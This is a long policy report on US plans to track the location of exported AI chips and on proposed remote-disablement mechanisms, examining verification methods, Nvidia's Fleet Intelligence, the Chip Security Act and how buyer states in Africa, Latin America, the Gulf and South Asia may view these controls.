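# How States in Africa, Latin America, the Gulf and South Asia View Location Tracking and Kill Switches in AI Chips

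## Chip tracking, remote disablement and the states that buy the chips

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training and running artificial intelligence models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the Californian company Nvidia, which data centres install by the thousand. Chip tracking, or location verification, means checking that an exported chip is at the location stated by its seller or in its export licence. Remote disablement, popularly called a kill switch, means stopping or slowing a chip from a distance. The United States is moving to require tracking of exported AI chips, and Nvidia has said it will require tracking from some foreign customers. Remote disablement remains a proposal. Both matter to governments in Africa, Latin America, the Gulf and South Asia because their own firms do not design the leading chips, so they must buy or rent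 them from abroad.

### Why Washington wants to know where the chips go

Nvidia and its American rival AMD design chips and pay contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Their lead rests on software as well as hardware. Nvidia has supplied programming tools for its GPUs since the 2000s, and much of the world's AI code depends on them. US export law covers American technology even when the chips are made abroad, so it still applies to a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Dubai.

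Since October 2022 that law has barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China unless the seller has a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has trouble enforcing the rule because it loses track of the chips. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as saying that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

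The number of chips smuggled is uncertain. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Two published calculations give similar numbers but count different things. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 "H100-equivalents", a measure of computing power in which one unit equals one Nvidia H100 chip. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures the world's AI hardware, estimates 466,000 physical chips. Many of those were newer and faster than the H100, so the report puts their computing power at about 660,000 H100-equivalents (with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total. An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), gave a median of around 140,000 chips for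 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

These ranges are wide because Epoch AI started from indictments and press investigations, then scaled up for undetected smuggling by assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling comes to light. Two cases, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine tenths of the computing power in its list of known diversions, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. It is safe to say that the trade is large, but the evidence is not enough to settle whether it is closer to 300,000 H100-equivalents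 or to five times that.

Nvidia long disputed that there was a problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasted his remark with a string of reported cases. In December 2026, after eleven hours of questioning in Congress, Huang admitted that some of the company's chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that Huang still could not, or would not, say how many.

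### Four powers over an exported chip

Control over chips covers four separate powers, though public debate tends to treat it as something a country either has or lacks. A buyer may worry about one of these powers but not the others.

The mildest of these powers, knowing where a chip is, exists in part. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers can use to prove the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it will require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's judgement that this and the measures announced with it were a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 GPUs, a small share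 of a world stock that Epoch AI's figures imply was about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Older methods also continue. Nvidia staff check customer sites after shipment, and BIS officials carry out inspections abroad. US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

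No law yet imposes a general duty to track exported chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would do so, and it is close to passing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the Chip Security Act's purpose by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

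A chip's location does not show who is using it. Data centres rent out computing power over the internet, so a GPU can stay where its licence says while doing work for a company that could never have bought it. Senator Tim Scott complained of this at a hearing on 3 December 2026, citing reports of Chinese developers working remotely on American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). US rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, now requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers and to obtain a licence before supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Nvidia reportedly goes further and asks neoclouds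 for customer lists before it allocates any chips, though it has published no such requirement (The Information, cited in Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). These measures rely on contracts and paperwork and don't require a new feature in the chip.

Washington can also deny a licence for the next order, and a supplier can turn a customer away or stop sending the drivers and firmware that keep a chip secure and able to run new software. These powers already exist in full. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the November controls extend to software and technology associated with the chips. But a buyer who is refused can still get chips through others. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, yet Megaspeed went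 on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to McGuire.

The power to stop a chip that a buyer has already installed is the most contentious part of the debate and the part with the least to report. Researchers have proposed designs, including a signed operating licence that expires. Without a valid licence, the chip would slow down or stop. No US law requires such a mechanism. Nvidia says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". This is a seller's assurance about its own product, so a cautious ministry would want a way to check it.

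Location tracking and remote disablement became linked in 2025, when Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips while Congress was considering the tracking bill. Nvidia responded by denying that its chips had kill switches. Transformer pointed out that the bill does not require kill switches and that the leading method of checking a chip's location does not need one. In Transformer's reading, Nvidia saw the same commercial problem in both, the loss of foreign customers' trust in its chips.

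Still, a buyer has some reason to consider the powers together. A chip that fails a location check gives BIS a lead, which may result in a refused licence. The buyer then cannot expand its computing capacity and, over time, loses security updates, but its existing computers keep running. Remote disablement would stop those computers, and a hospital or tax office that depended on them might have to stop work too.

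Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report of the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, define AI sovereignty broadly, as a range of strategies for making independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure. They find several motives behind it, including economic gain, models that speak the local language and the continuity of critical systems. Chip controls affect the last of these most directly. Sovereignty in this narrower sense is control over whether one's own systems keep running, and a state can have it even if it imports every chip it uses. Tracking alone doesn't reduce that control, a supplier's refusal to sell more chips weakens it over the years, and remote disablement would give some of it to whoever held the switch. Governments may still object to tracking because a register of where a country's AI chips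 are is useful intelligence. Tanner and colleagues list foreign surveillance among the fears that drive sovereignty policies.

### Why a measure aimed at China reaches other states

States outside the frontier are those whose firms neither design the leading AI chips nor train the leading models. They vary widely. Tanner and colleagues class India as a "coordinated stack builder", strong in several of the layers that AI depends on, while many African and Latin American states are only beginning to deploy AI. US chip controls don't target any of these states but still affect them, first because they buy chips. A tracking requirement attached to exported chips would apply to a university in Nairobi as much as to a shell company in Kuala Lumpur.

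Among the states that buy the chips, the Gulf monarchies are building large data centres to serve foreign as well as domestic customers. The November rule applies to data centres "wherever located", so a foreign agency can influence who may rent machines on a host state's soil.

The third reason is suspicion. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, told Transformer that chips smuggled to China usually go through a distributor or shell company in a third country, which imports them legally, relabels them and sends them on. Most of the known routes cross Southeast Asia, but AI Frontiers recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. In November 2026 BIS named Brazil, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as carrying a higher than normal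 risk of diversion. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Brazil, unless the recipient is a company with its headquarters in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements. An American cloud firm in São Paulo can therefore avoid the licence requirement that its Brazilian competitor faces. The commerce secretary can add more countries to the list.

### How to tell what a government thinks

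Few of these governments have commented publicly on location checks or kill switches in chips, so their views have to be inferred from several kinds of evidence, some more reliable than others.

The strongest evidence of a state's view is an official statement, such as a minister's speech, a strategy paper or a formal comment on a US rule. Such a statement commits the government, although a speech to a home audience may promise more independence than the government's chip purchases will provide. Signed terms are the next best evidence. If a state accepts inspections in exchange for chips, that shows what it will tolerate given its bargaining position at the time, but not that it considers the terms fair.

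Purchases are harder to interpret. A ministry that orders processors from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, may fear a kill switch in American chips. It may just as well have chosen Huawei for a loan, or for a delivery date that Nvidia could not match. A purchase is evidence of concern about sovereignty only when other evidence rules out these more ordinary explanations.

Commentary by think tanks and companies ranks last. Much of it comes from Washington, and many of the commentators have a stake in the issue. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Brookings discloses donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC. Commentators often describe how foreign governments will feel without citing evidence from those governments. Transformer's article, for example, warns that tracked chips could drive foreign buyers away, but the only foreign government it names as an objector is China's.

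Silence is the most common response, and it does not imply consent or objection. A government may say nothing because its officials have never looked at the matter, because it buys too few chips to care, or because it is bargaining in private. It may also be cautious. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system, and a state that wants its licences approved has little to gain from a public quarrel over tracking.

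The US government wants two things from these states. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release for the November rule, gives the aims as promoting the global adoption of American technology and keeping it from those who would exploit it. Whether these aims are compatible depends on the buyers. Transformer reports an argument that compulsory tracking could make Huawei the more attractive supplier. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that once BIS can check where chips are, it can approve more exports, and countries will have less reason to settle for Chinese chips.

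Both predictions concern whether concern for sovereignty pushes states towards hardware without these controls. The clearest evidence would come from a government that could have bought American chips with tracking but chose weaker ones to keep control of its own systems. A state that buys Chinese chips because Washington refused it a licence is not evidence either way, because it could not choose American ones.

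## How a chip's location is checked and how a chip could be disabled

What a buyer gives up by accepting tracking depends on how it works. The oldest way to check a chip's location is to send an inspector. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspection as highly effective but too costly for routine use. Smugglers can also fool an inspector. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege that the accused set out replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

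Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS ask for randomly selected chips by serial number. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, since data centres already swap out GPUs that fail. A host government could still dislike its companies having to hand equipment to a foreign mission within two days.

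Electronic checks avoid most of these visits, but Transformer explains that GPS works badly inside data centres. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that shaped much of the later debate, favours timing a chip's replies over a network, which is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspection and network timing met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the CSET team had also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did.

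### Timing a signed reply

The timing method, called delay-based location verification, uses a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends the result back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and records how long the exchange took. The number is different every time, so an old reply can't be reused. The signature is a form of attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it runs.

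The time sets a limit on the distance:

d ≤ v·t / 2

Here d is the distance between the chip and the server, t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. In optical fibre v is about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 1 millisecond (ms) puts the chip within 100 km of the server, and a round trip of 10 ms puts it within 1,000 km. A regulator wanting a margin of safety could use the full speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, which raises those limits to 150 km and 1,500 km.

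The formula gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Routers, detours in the cable and the chip's own computing time all lengthen t, so the circle's radius is always larger than the true distance. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server, but a chip that replies slowly could be near or far. With several landmark servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

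If a landmark server in Dubai checks a GPU in Abu Dhabi, about 120 km away, the round trip takes at least 1.2 ms, even over a perfectly straight cable. If the reply takes 2 ms, the GPU could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 200 km, which reaches the coast of Iran, a country under US embargo. At 10 ms, the circle contains the capitals of all six Gulf monarchies and much of southern Iran. Even if the owner has done nothing wrong, this measurement can't prove it. If the server were in Abu Dhabi and the reply took 1 ms, the circle would contain only Emirati land and the surrounding sea.

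A location check is less precise when the nearest server is further away, as an example from East Africa shows. Kigali is about 750 km from Nairobi, so a chip there could never answer a server in Nairobi in less than 7.5 ms. A reply in 10 ms would be quick for that route, but it would only place the chip within 1,000 km of Nairobi. That circle includes the capitals of Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania, Rwanda, Burundi and South Sudan, along with part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the network routed the traffic through southern Europe, the round trip could take 120 ms. The radius would then be 12,000 km, and the circle would include Beijing, which is about 9,200 km from Nairobi.

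A rough location estimate may be enough for Washington's main purpose, keeping chips out of China. A chip within 1,000 km of Nairobi is not in China, whichever East African country it is in. A rough estimate is not enough when an export licence names a particular country or building, or when a banned destination is close by, as Iran is to the Gulf states. An honest owner would then have to prove the chip's location another way, probably through a video check or a visit.

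### How accurate the method is

Most estimates of accuracy fall between about 30 and 100 km. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a Tech Times report that CSET puts the figure at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. By the formula, a circle with that radius requires a reply within about 0.3 ms. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives roughly 50 miles (80 km). A briefing also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, informed by interviews with seven academics, cites a 2022 study by Kohls and colleagues with a median error below 100 km, which means up to half of the errors could have been larger than that. The briefing notes that accuracy depends on the regional network and the number of landmark servers nearby, so these figures may not hold in Kigali or Karachi.

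Estimates of how many servers the world would need vary. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, quotes the 2024 IAPS paper as saying "several dozen" and gives that paper's cost estimate as under $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald draw on the same paper but give under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Even the highest estimate is small compared with a large chip maker's profits, so cost alone is unlikely to keep the number of servers low.

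The location of the landmark servers matters more to these states. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks near places with a high risk of diversion. That makes sense for catching smugglers, but it could leave honest buyers in lower-risk regions with the least precise location estimates. A government that wanted its data centres cleared quickly would therefore have a reason to host a foreign-run server. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would take the job away from the chip makers, but a US agency would still certify whoever ran them.

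A chip can respond to a timing check only once it is installed, powered and connected, so the method cannot detect theft from a warehouse or lorry. Well-resourced actors may also be able to fake a chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method as highly effective, because they consider a check useful if it makes evasion more expensive. The CSET team is less positive, citing "significant shortcomings" that it says have had too little attention. Because locations might be faked, a clean timing record does not fully prove compliance, so an honest buyer may still face inspections.

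### Recognising a chip by its fingerprint

Timing is useful only if the server can be sure which chip replied. If someone with physical access extracted the secret key, another device could answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose recognising the chip by small manufacturing differences.

The method makes the GPU's many processing units compete to add one to a shared counter. Slight differences in the hardware affect the order in which they succeed, and that order over many rounds is the fingerprint. The server sends a seed, a number that changes which parts of the chip compete and how long each one waits. Every seed produces a different fingerprint on the same GPU, so an owner can't record one answer and replay it later. The manufacturer would register each chip's fingerprints before sale, and servers would request them again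 afterwards.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, running each of two seeds ten times on every GPU, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered fingerprints and the other two as later checks. Matching a single check to the closest registered fingerprint identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match of two checks raised accuracy to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval whose lower bound was 98.5 per cent.

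That is a good result from a very small sample. A large data centre has thousands of GPUs, and if the single-check error rate stayed the same, checking 10,000 of them once would misidentify about 120. Tee and Happel expect larger numbers of GPUs to require more fingerprints per chip. They have yet to show that a fingerprint stays stable as a chip ages, travels or heats up, or that nobody could imitate it. The runs were also slow, at about 2.9 seconds each, and an uncertainty of one millisecond in that time adds 100 km to the distance bound.

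The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, so the experiment is relevant to chips that many buyers already own. Nvidia's fleet software offers no attestation for Hopper chips. Fingerprinting might serve as a substitute, although registering a chip after its sale would require trusting the owner to present the right chip.

### What Fleet Intelligence sends to Nvidia

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia is making compulsory for foreign neoclouds, is mostly a maintenance tool. The operator installs a small program, called the agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent gathers readings such as power draw, temperature, utilisation and hardware errors from the host computer, the GPUs, the links between GPUs and the network. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* distinguishes these recurring readings from a description of each machine, which the agent sends once, then again whenever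 the machine changes.

The data go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the operator can view its fleet on a dashboard. Nvidia also collects anonymous fault data from all its customers to predict failures. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say, when it announced the new requirement, whether BIS will receive any of these data outside audits.

For attestation, the GPU measures its own configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device. A second Nvidia service compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. The software supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Hopper chips can join the fleet and send readings, but not attest to their configuration. This limit comes partly from the software, since Ansari describes attestation functions already built into the Hopper H100, and Avellar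 and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype of delay-based checking on that chip.

Nvidia has given less detail about how the tool finds a location. According to its installation guide, an operator enrolling a machine enters a "compute zone" that groups machines by site. The operator supplies this label, so it does not prove where the machine is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. This is consistent with Avellar and Grunewald's account, in which Nvidia confirmed that it was developing a check based on delays to its own servers. If the tool works this way, Nvidia measures the delay and decides whether its own chips pass, and the host state has no role in the check.

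Nvidia says the agent collects only machine data, which would leave out a customer's files and models. But Ansari cites software that used power consumption, network traffic and the activity of processors and memory to distinguish AI training from other computing, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Fleet Intelligence collects several of the same readings, so Nvidia could probably tell when a defence ministry's cluster was training a model, though not what the model was for. Researchers have shown that training can be detected this way only where operators cooperated and did not try to disguise their work.

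Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and unable to change how a GPU is configured or runs, so it cannot stop a chip. Buyers can check this because Nvidia has published the agent's source code. The firmware inside the GPU is harder to check. On the H100, a secure start-up process verifies that the firmware carries a valid signature, so owners can't simply substitute their own. A firmware update could add new functions, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sees an advantage in location checks needing only new software. Owners can refuse an update, but may then miss security fixes.

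### Designs for stopping or slowing a chip

Ansari grades each mechanism on a four-step scale: "currently deployable" (production systems or working prototypes exist), "near-term" (engineers could build it without new research), "requires R&D" (it is plausible but has no working prototype), and "speculative" (there is no clear route to a prototype). Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term and remote disablement as requiring R&D, adding that disablement is politically speculative because of concerns about sovereignty.

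The best-developed proposal is the expiring operating licence. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. A block generates a random number, and the issuer replies with a signed licence. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits, then tops up an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its circuitry and the chip fails. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The obstacle is that chip makers would have to design and manufacture new chips, which takes years.

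A second design puts the control in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure. All data to and from the AI chip must pass through this processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the processor can wipe its secrets and blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip. Because the damage is permanent, an owner would also want to know how often the tamper detection might trigger by mistake.

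An expired licence could slow a chip drastically instead of stopping it. Under Offline Licensing, a scheme from the research organisation RAND, a GPU without a valid licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs does the work of 100. The owner could perhaps recover its data and shut the cluster down safely, but a public service that depended on it would stop working. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features by licence and whose buyers already accept a mild form of the idea.

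Geofencing ties a licence to a location check, so the chip works only while it can show that it is inside an approved area. An inaccurate measurement, such as one caused by a slow reply from Kigali, leads to questions under tracking alone but could shut down a lawful data centre under a strict geofence. The trade press is more optimistic than Ansari about whether the technology is ready. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes "mature methods" that can restrict where a chip works. The two may differ partly because Ansari is asking whether a lock would hold against an owner determined to break it.

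Another proposal would slow the connections between chips instead of the chips themselves. In one version, from a BIS request for comment, GPUs would communicate at full speed only within an approved group and at less than 1 gigabyte per second outside it. Buyers could run existing models but would struggle to train the largest ones. States might find this limit easier to accept because it is fixed in the hardware, so no foreign issuer could tighten it later. Ansari rates the proposal speculative at chip level and notes that developers are getting better at training models over slow connections, so the limit may not achieve much.

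Ansari cites an estimate that the more ambitious hardware controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carry them. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, these controls would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Manufacturers cannot add new circuits to a chip after delivery, so licensing designs that need them would not affect the GPUs now going into Indian and Gulf data centres.

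Ansari, however, rates a licence built on security features already in commercial chips as near-term, while one that could resist a hostile government with physical access "requires R&D". A licence that can restrict a rule-following buyer, such as a hospital, is therefore closer to being ready than one that can stop a smuggling network, so an early version would affect law-abiding buyers first.

### When the issuer refuses, fails or is hacked

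If an issuer refuses to renew a licence, the chip works only until the current one expires, so a 30-day licence gives the owner at most 30 days to negotiate or move the work elsewhere. A one-year licence would give the owner far more security, but it would weaken the issuer's control because a smuggled chip could also run for up to a year.

A licensed chip would stop if it received no new licence, whether the issuer had refused one or suffered an outage. The chip's owner would therefore depend on the issuer's computers, staff and budget as well as its willingness to renew. Loading the licence from a file would protect against a cut cable, but not against a failure at the issuer.

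If hackers blocked the system that issues licences, licences could lapse in every country that relied on it. Hackers who stole the signing key could license any chip, including smuggled ones. In Petrie's design the matching public key is part of the chip's circuitry, so a software update could not replace it, and the chips themselves would have to be replaced unless the designers had built in a spare key.

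Failures in a tracking system are milder than failures in a kill switch. If a landmark server goes offline, it leaves only a gap in the location record. A break-in could put a chip's owner under false suspicion or leak a list of the country's AI hardware, and such a leak could be serious for a defence ministry.

Ansari argues that the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable". Ansari is an academic making a forecast, and cites no government to support it. Some researchers have proposed sharing the permission among several states, but only in outline.

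| Feature | What a foreign authority learns | What it can do | Does it exist in products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location check | That the chip is within a certain distance of a server | Ask questions, send inspectors or refuse future exports | Prototype on the H100; Fleet Intelligence reportedly uses communication delays |
| Attestation | Which chip replied and whether its firmware is as expected | Flag a missing or altered chip | Yes; in Fleet Intelligence, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin only |
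| GPU fingerprinting | Which chip replied, without relying on a stored key | Flag a substitute chip | No; tested on 24 GPUs |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia receives machine readings; BIS can see identity and location in an audit | Nothing to the chip itself, according to Nvidia | Yes; on more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Operating licence | At least which chips seek renewal | Stop or slow the chip by withholding renewal | Not in AI chips; Intel has sold licensed processor features |
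| Geofencing | Whether the chip can prove it is in an approved area | Stop the chip if the proof fails | Not in AI chips; requires R&D |
| Throttling on expiry | Nothing beyond what the licence system records | Cut performance, to 1 per cent in RAND's scheme | Not in AI chips; requires R&D |
| Fixed limit on links between chips | Nothing | Nothing after sale; the limit is set in the hardware | No; speculative |

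## What US law and Nvidia's sales terms require of foreign buyers

In early December 2026, foreign buyers of AI chips faced two new requirements and a possible third. The Commerce Department's remote access rule took effect on 19 November, and Nvidia announced on 30 November that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence. The Chip Security Act, still before Congress, would make some form of tracking a legal condition of export.

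### Two versions of the Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 and leads it with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Their first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Commerce would then study whether the chips needed further mechanisms, and would have to require any it found appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a critique of the bill, describes the study as covering mechanisms that check a chip's workload or change how it functions, "either through performance degradation or a kill switch". The original bill could therefore have led Commerce to require remote disablement, though the bill itself did not require it.

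The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a much-changed version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes long passages of that version and compares them with the original. Rehman is a blogger who wants a stricter law and admits having no legal experience, so the quoted passages are better evidence than the commentary.

| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 committee version |
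|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification | A mechanism that can verify whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern" |
| Deadline for it | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What must be reported to BIS | "Credible information" that a chip is in an unauthorised place or that someone has tampered with it | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, including evidence of tampering |
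| Study of further mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years |
| What follows the study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them, within two years of finishing the study |

The March text is easier for most foreign buyers to satisfy, because Commerce need only learn whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden. A slow network reply from Kigali that places a chip somewhere in East Africa would be enough. The committee also widened the list of acceptable methods. A "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. A data centre could therefore comply by having its servers counted, if Commerce accepted that. Commerce would choose the method, so a state that prefers inspectors to network checks, or the reverse, would have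 to persuade Commerce to allow it.

The committee's March text is harsher than the original in one respect. The original required a report only when an exporter had a positive reason to think a chip had gone astray, but an inconclusive check is now enough, after a reasonable time for someone to verify or repair the mechanism. Honest owners with poor network connections are the most likely to produce inconclusive checks. Commerce would write the detailed reporting rule in consultation with the public, and could soften the requirement by accepting a photograph or a local audit as confirmation.

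The requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A GPU already running in Nairobi would not need a mechanism while it stayed with its owner, but selling it to another Kenyan company would count as a transfer and trigger the requirement. Electronic checks are hard to add to older chips, so audits may be the only practical way to meet the requirement when reselling them. A separate clause allows Commerce to keep a register of each exported advanced chip's location and user. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because it could help verify a future AI treaty. A foreign defence ministry might see it as a way for the US government to track the ministry's computing capacity.

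If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and the study by December 2028. Commerce could then impose further mechanisms until about December 2030. These are the latest possible dates, and Rehman urges Americans to press Commerce to move faster.

Under another clause in the committee's text, the Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch or geofencing, so nobody could cite the Act as compelling a manufacturer to build in remote disablement. But the bill does not prohibit remote disablement either, so it gives buyers no certainty that their chips will be free of it. A chip maker could still add a kill switch by choice, and a later Congress could demand one. BIS can already attach conditions to individual export licences, and a condition about disablement would not depend on the Act. It is less clear whether Commerce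 could choose a disabling mechanism after its study. Because the choice would be at its discretion, Commerce could argue that the Act permitted the mechanism without requiring it.

### Into the annual defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave the bill new urgency and that the committee approved it by voice vote, but wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page records a vote of 42 to 0. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, argued in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States can export advanced chips only if it is confident they will not reach the Chinese military.

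In July supporters moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The bill passes nearly every year, so a measure inside it has a far better chance of becoming law than one that needs its own vote in each chamber. Chow (2026) reported the Chinese reaction in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

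Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on 3 December, though Congress still had to vote. Politico called this a "significant endorsement" and the first time Scott had signalled support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 7 December Scott told Fox News that three major bills could accompany the next legislation to become law, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026). The same day IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to act without delay. Rehman expected the final text to appear in December. Until it does, the March version is the best available guide, though negotiators may have changed the deadlines, the list of methods or the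 clause on kill switches.

The political pressure behind the bill is unlikely to fade soon. IANS cites a Ronald Reagan Institute survey in which 57 per cent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 per cent opposed them. The survey question was about China, so the results do not show what Americans think about tracking chips in Kenya or Brazil.

### The remote access rule

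The Chip Security Act concerns where chips are, while the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026, which is already in force, concerns who uses them. The rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces that position to advice BIS gave in January 2009 and repeated in 2014.

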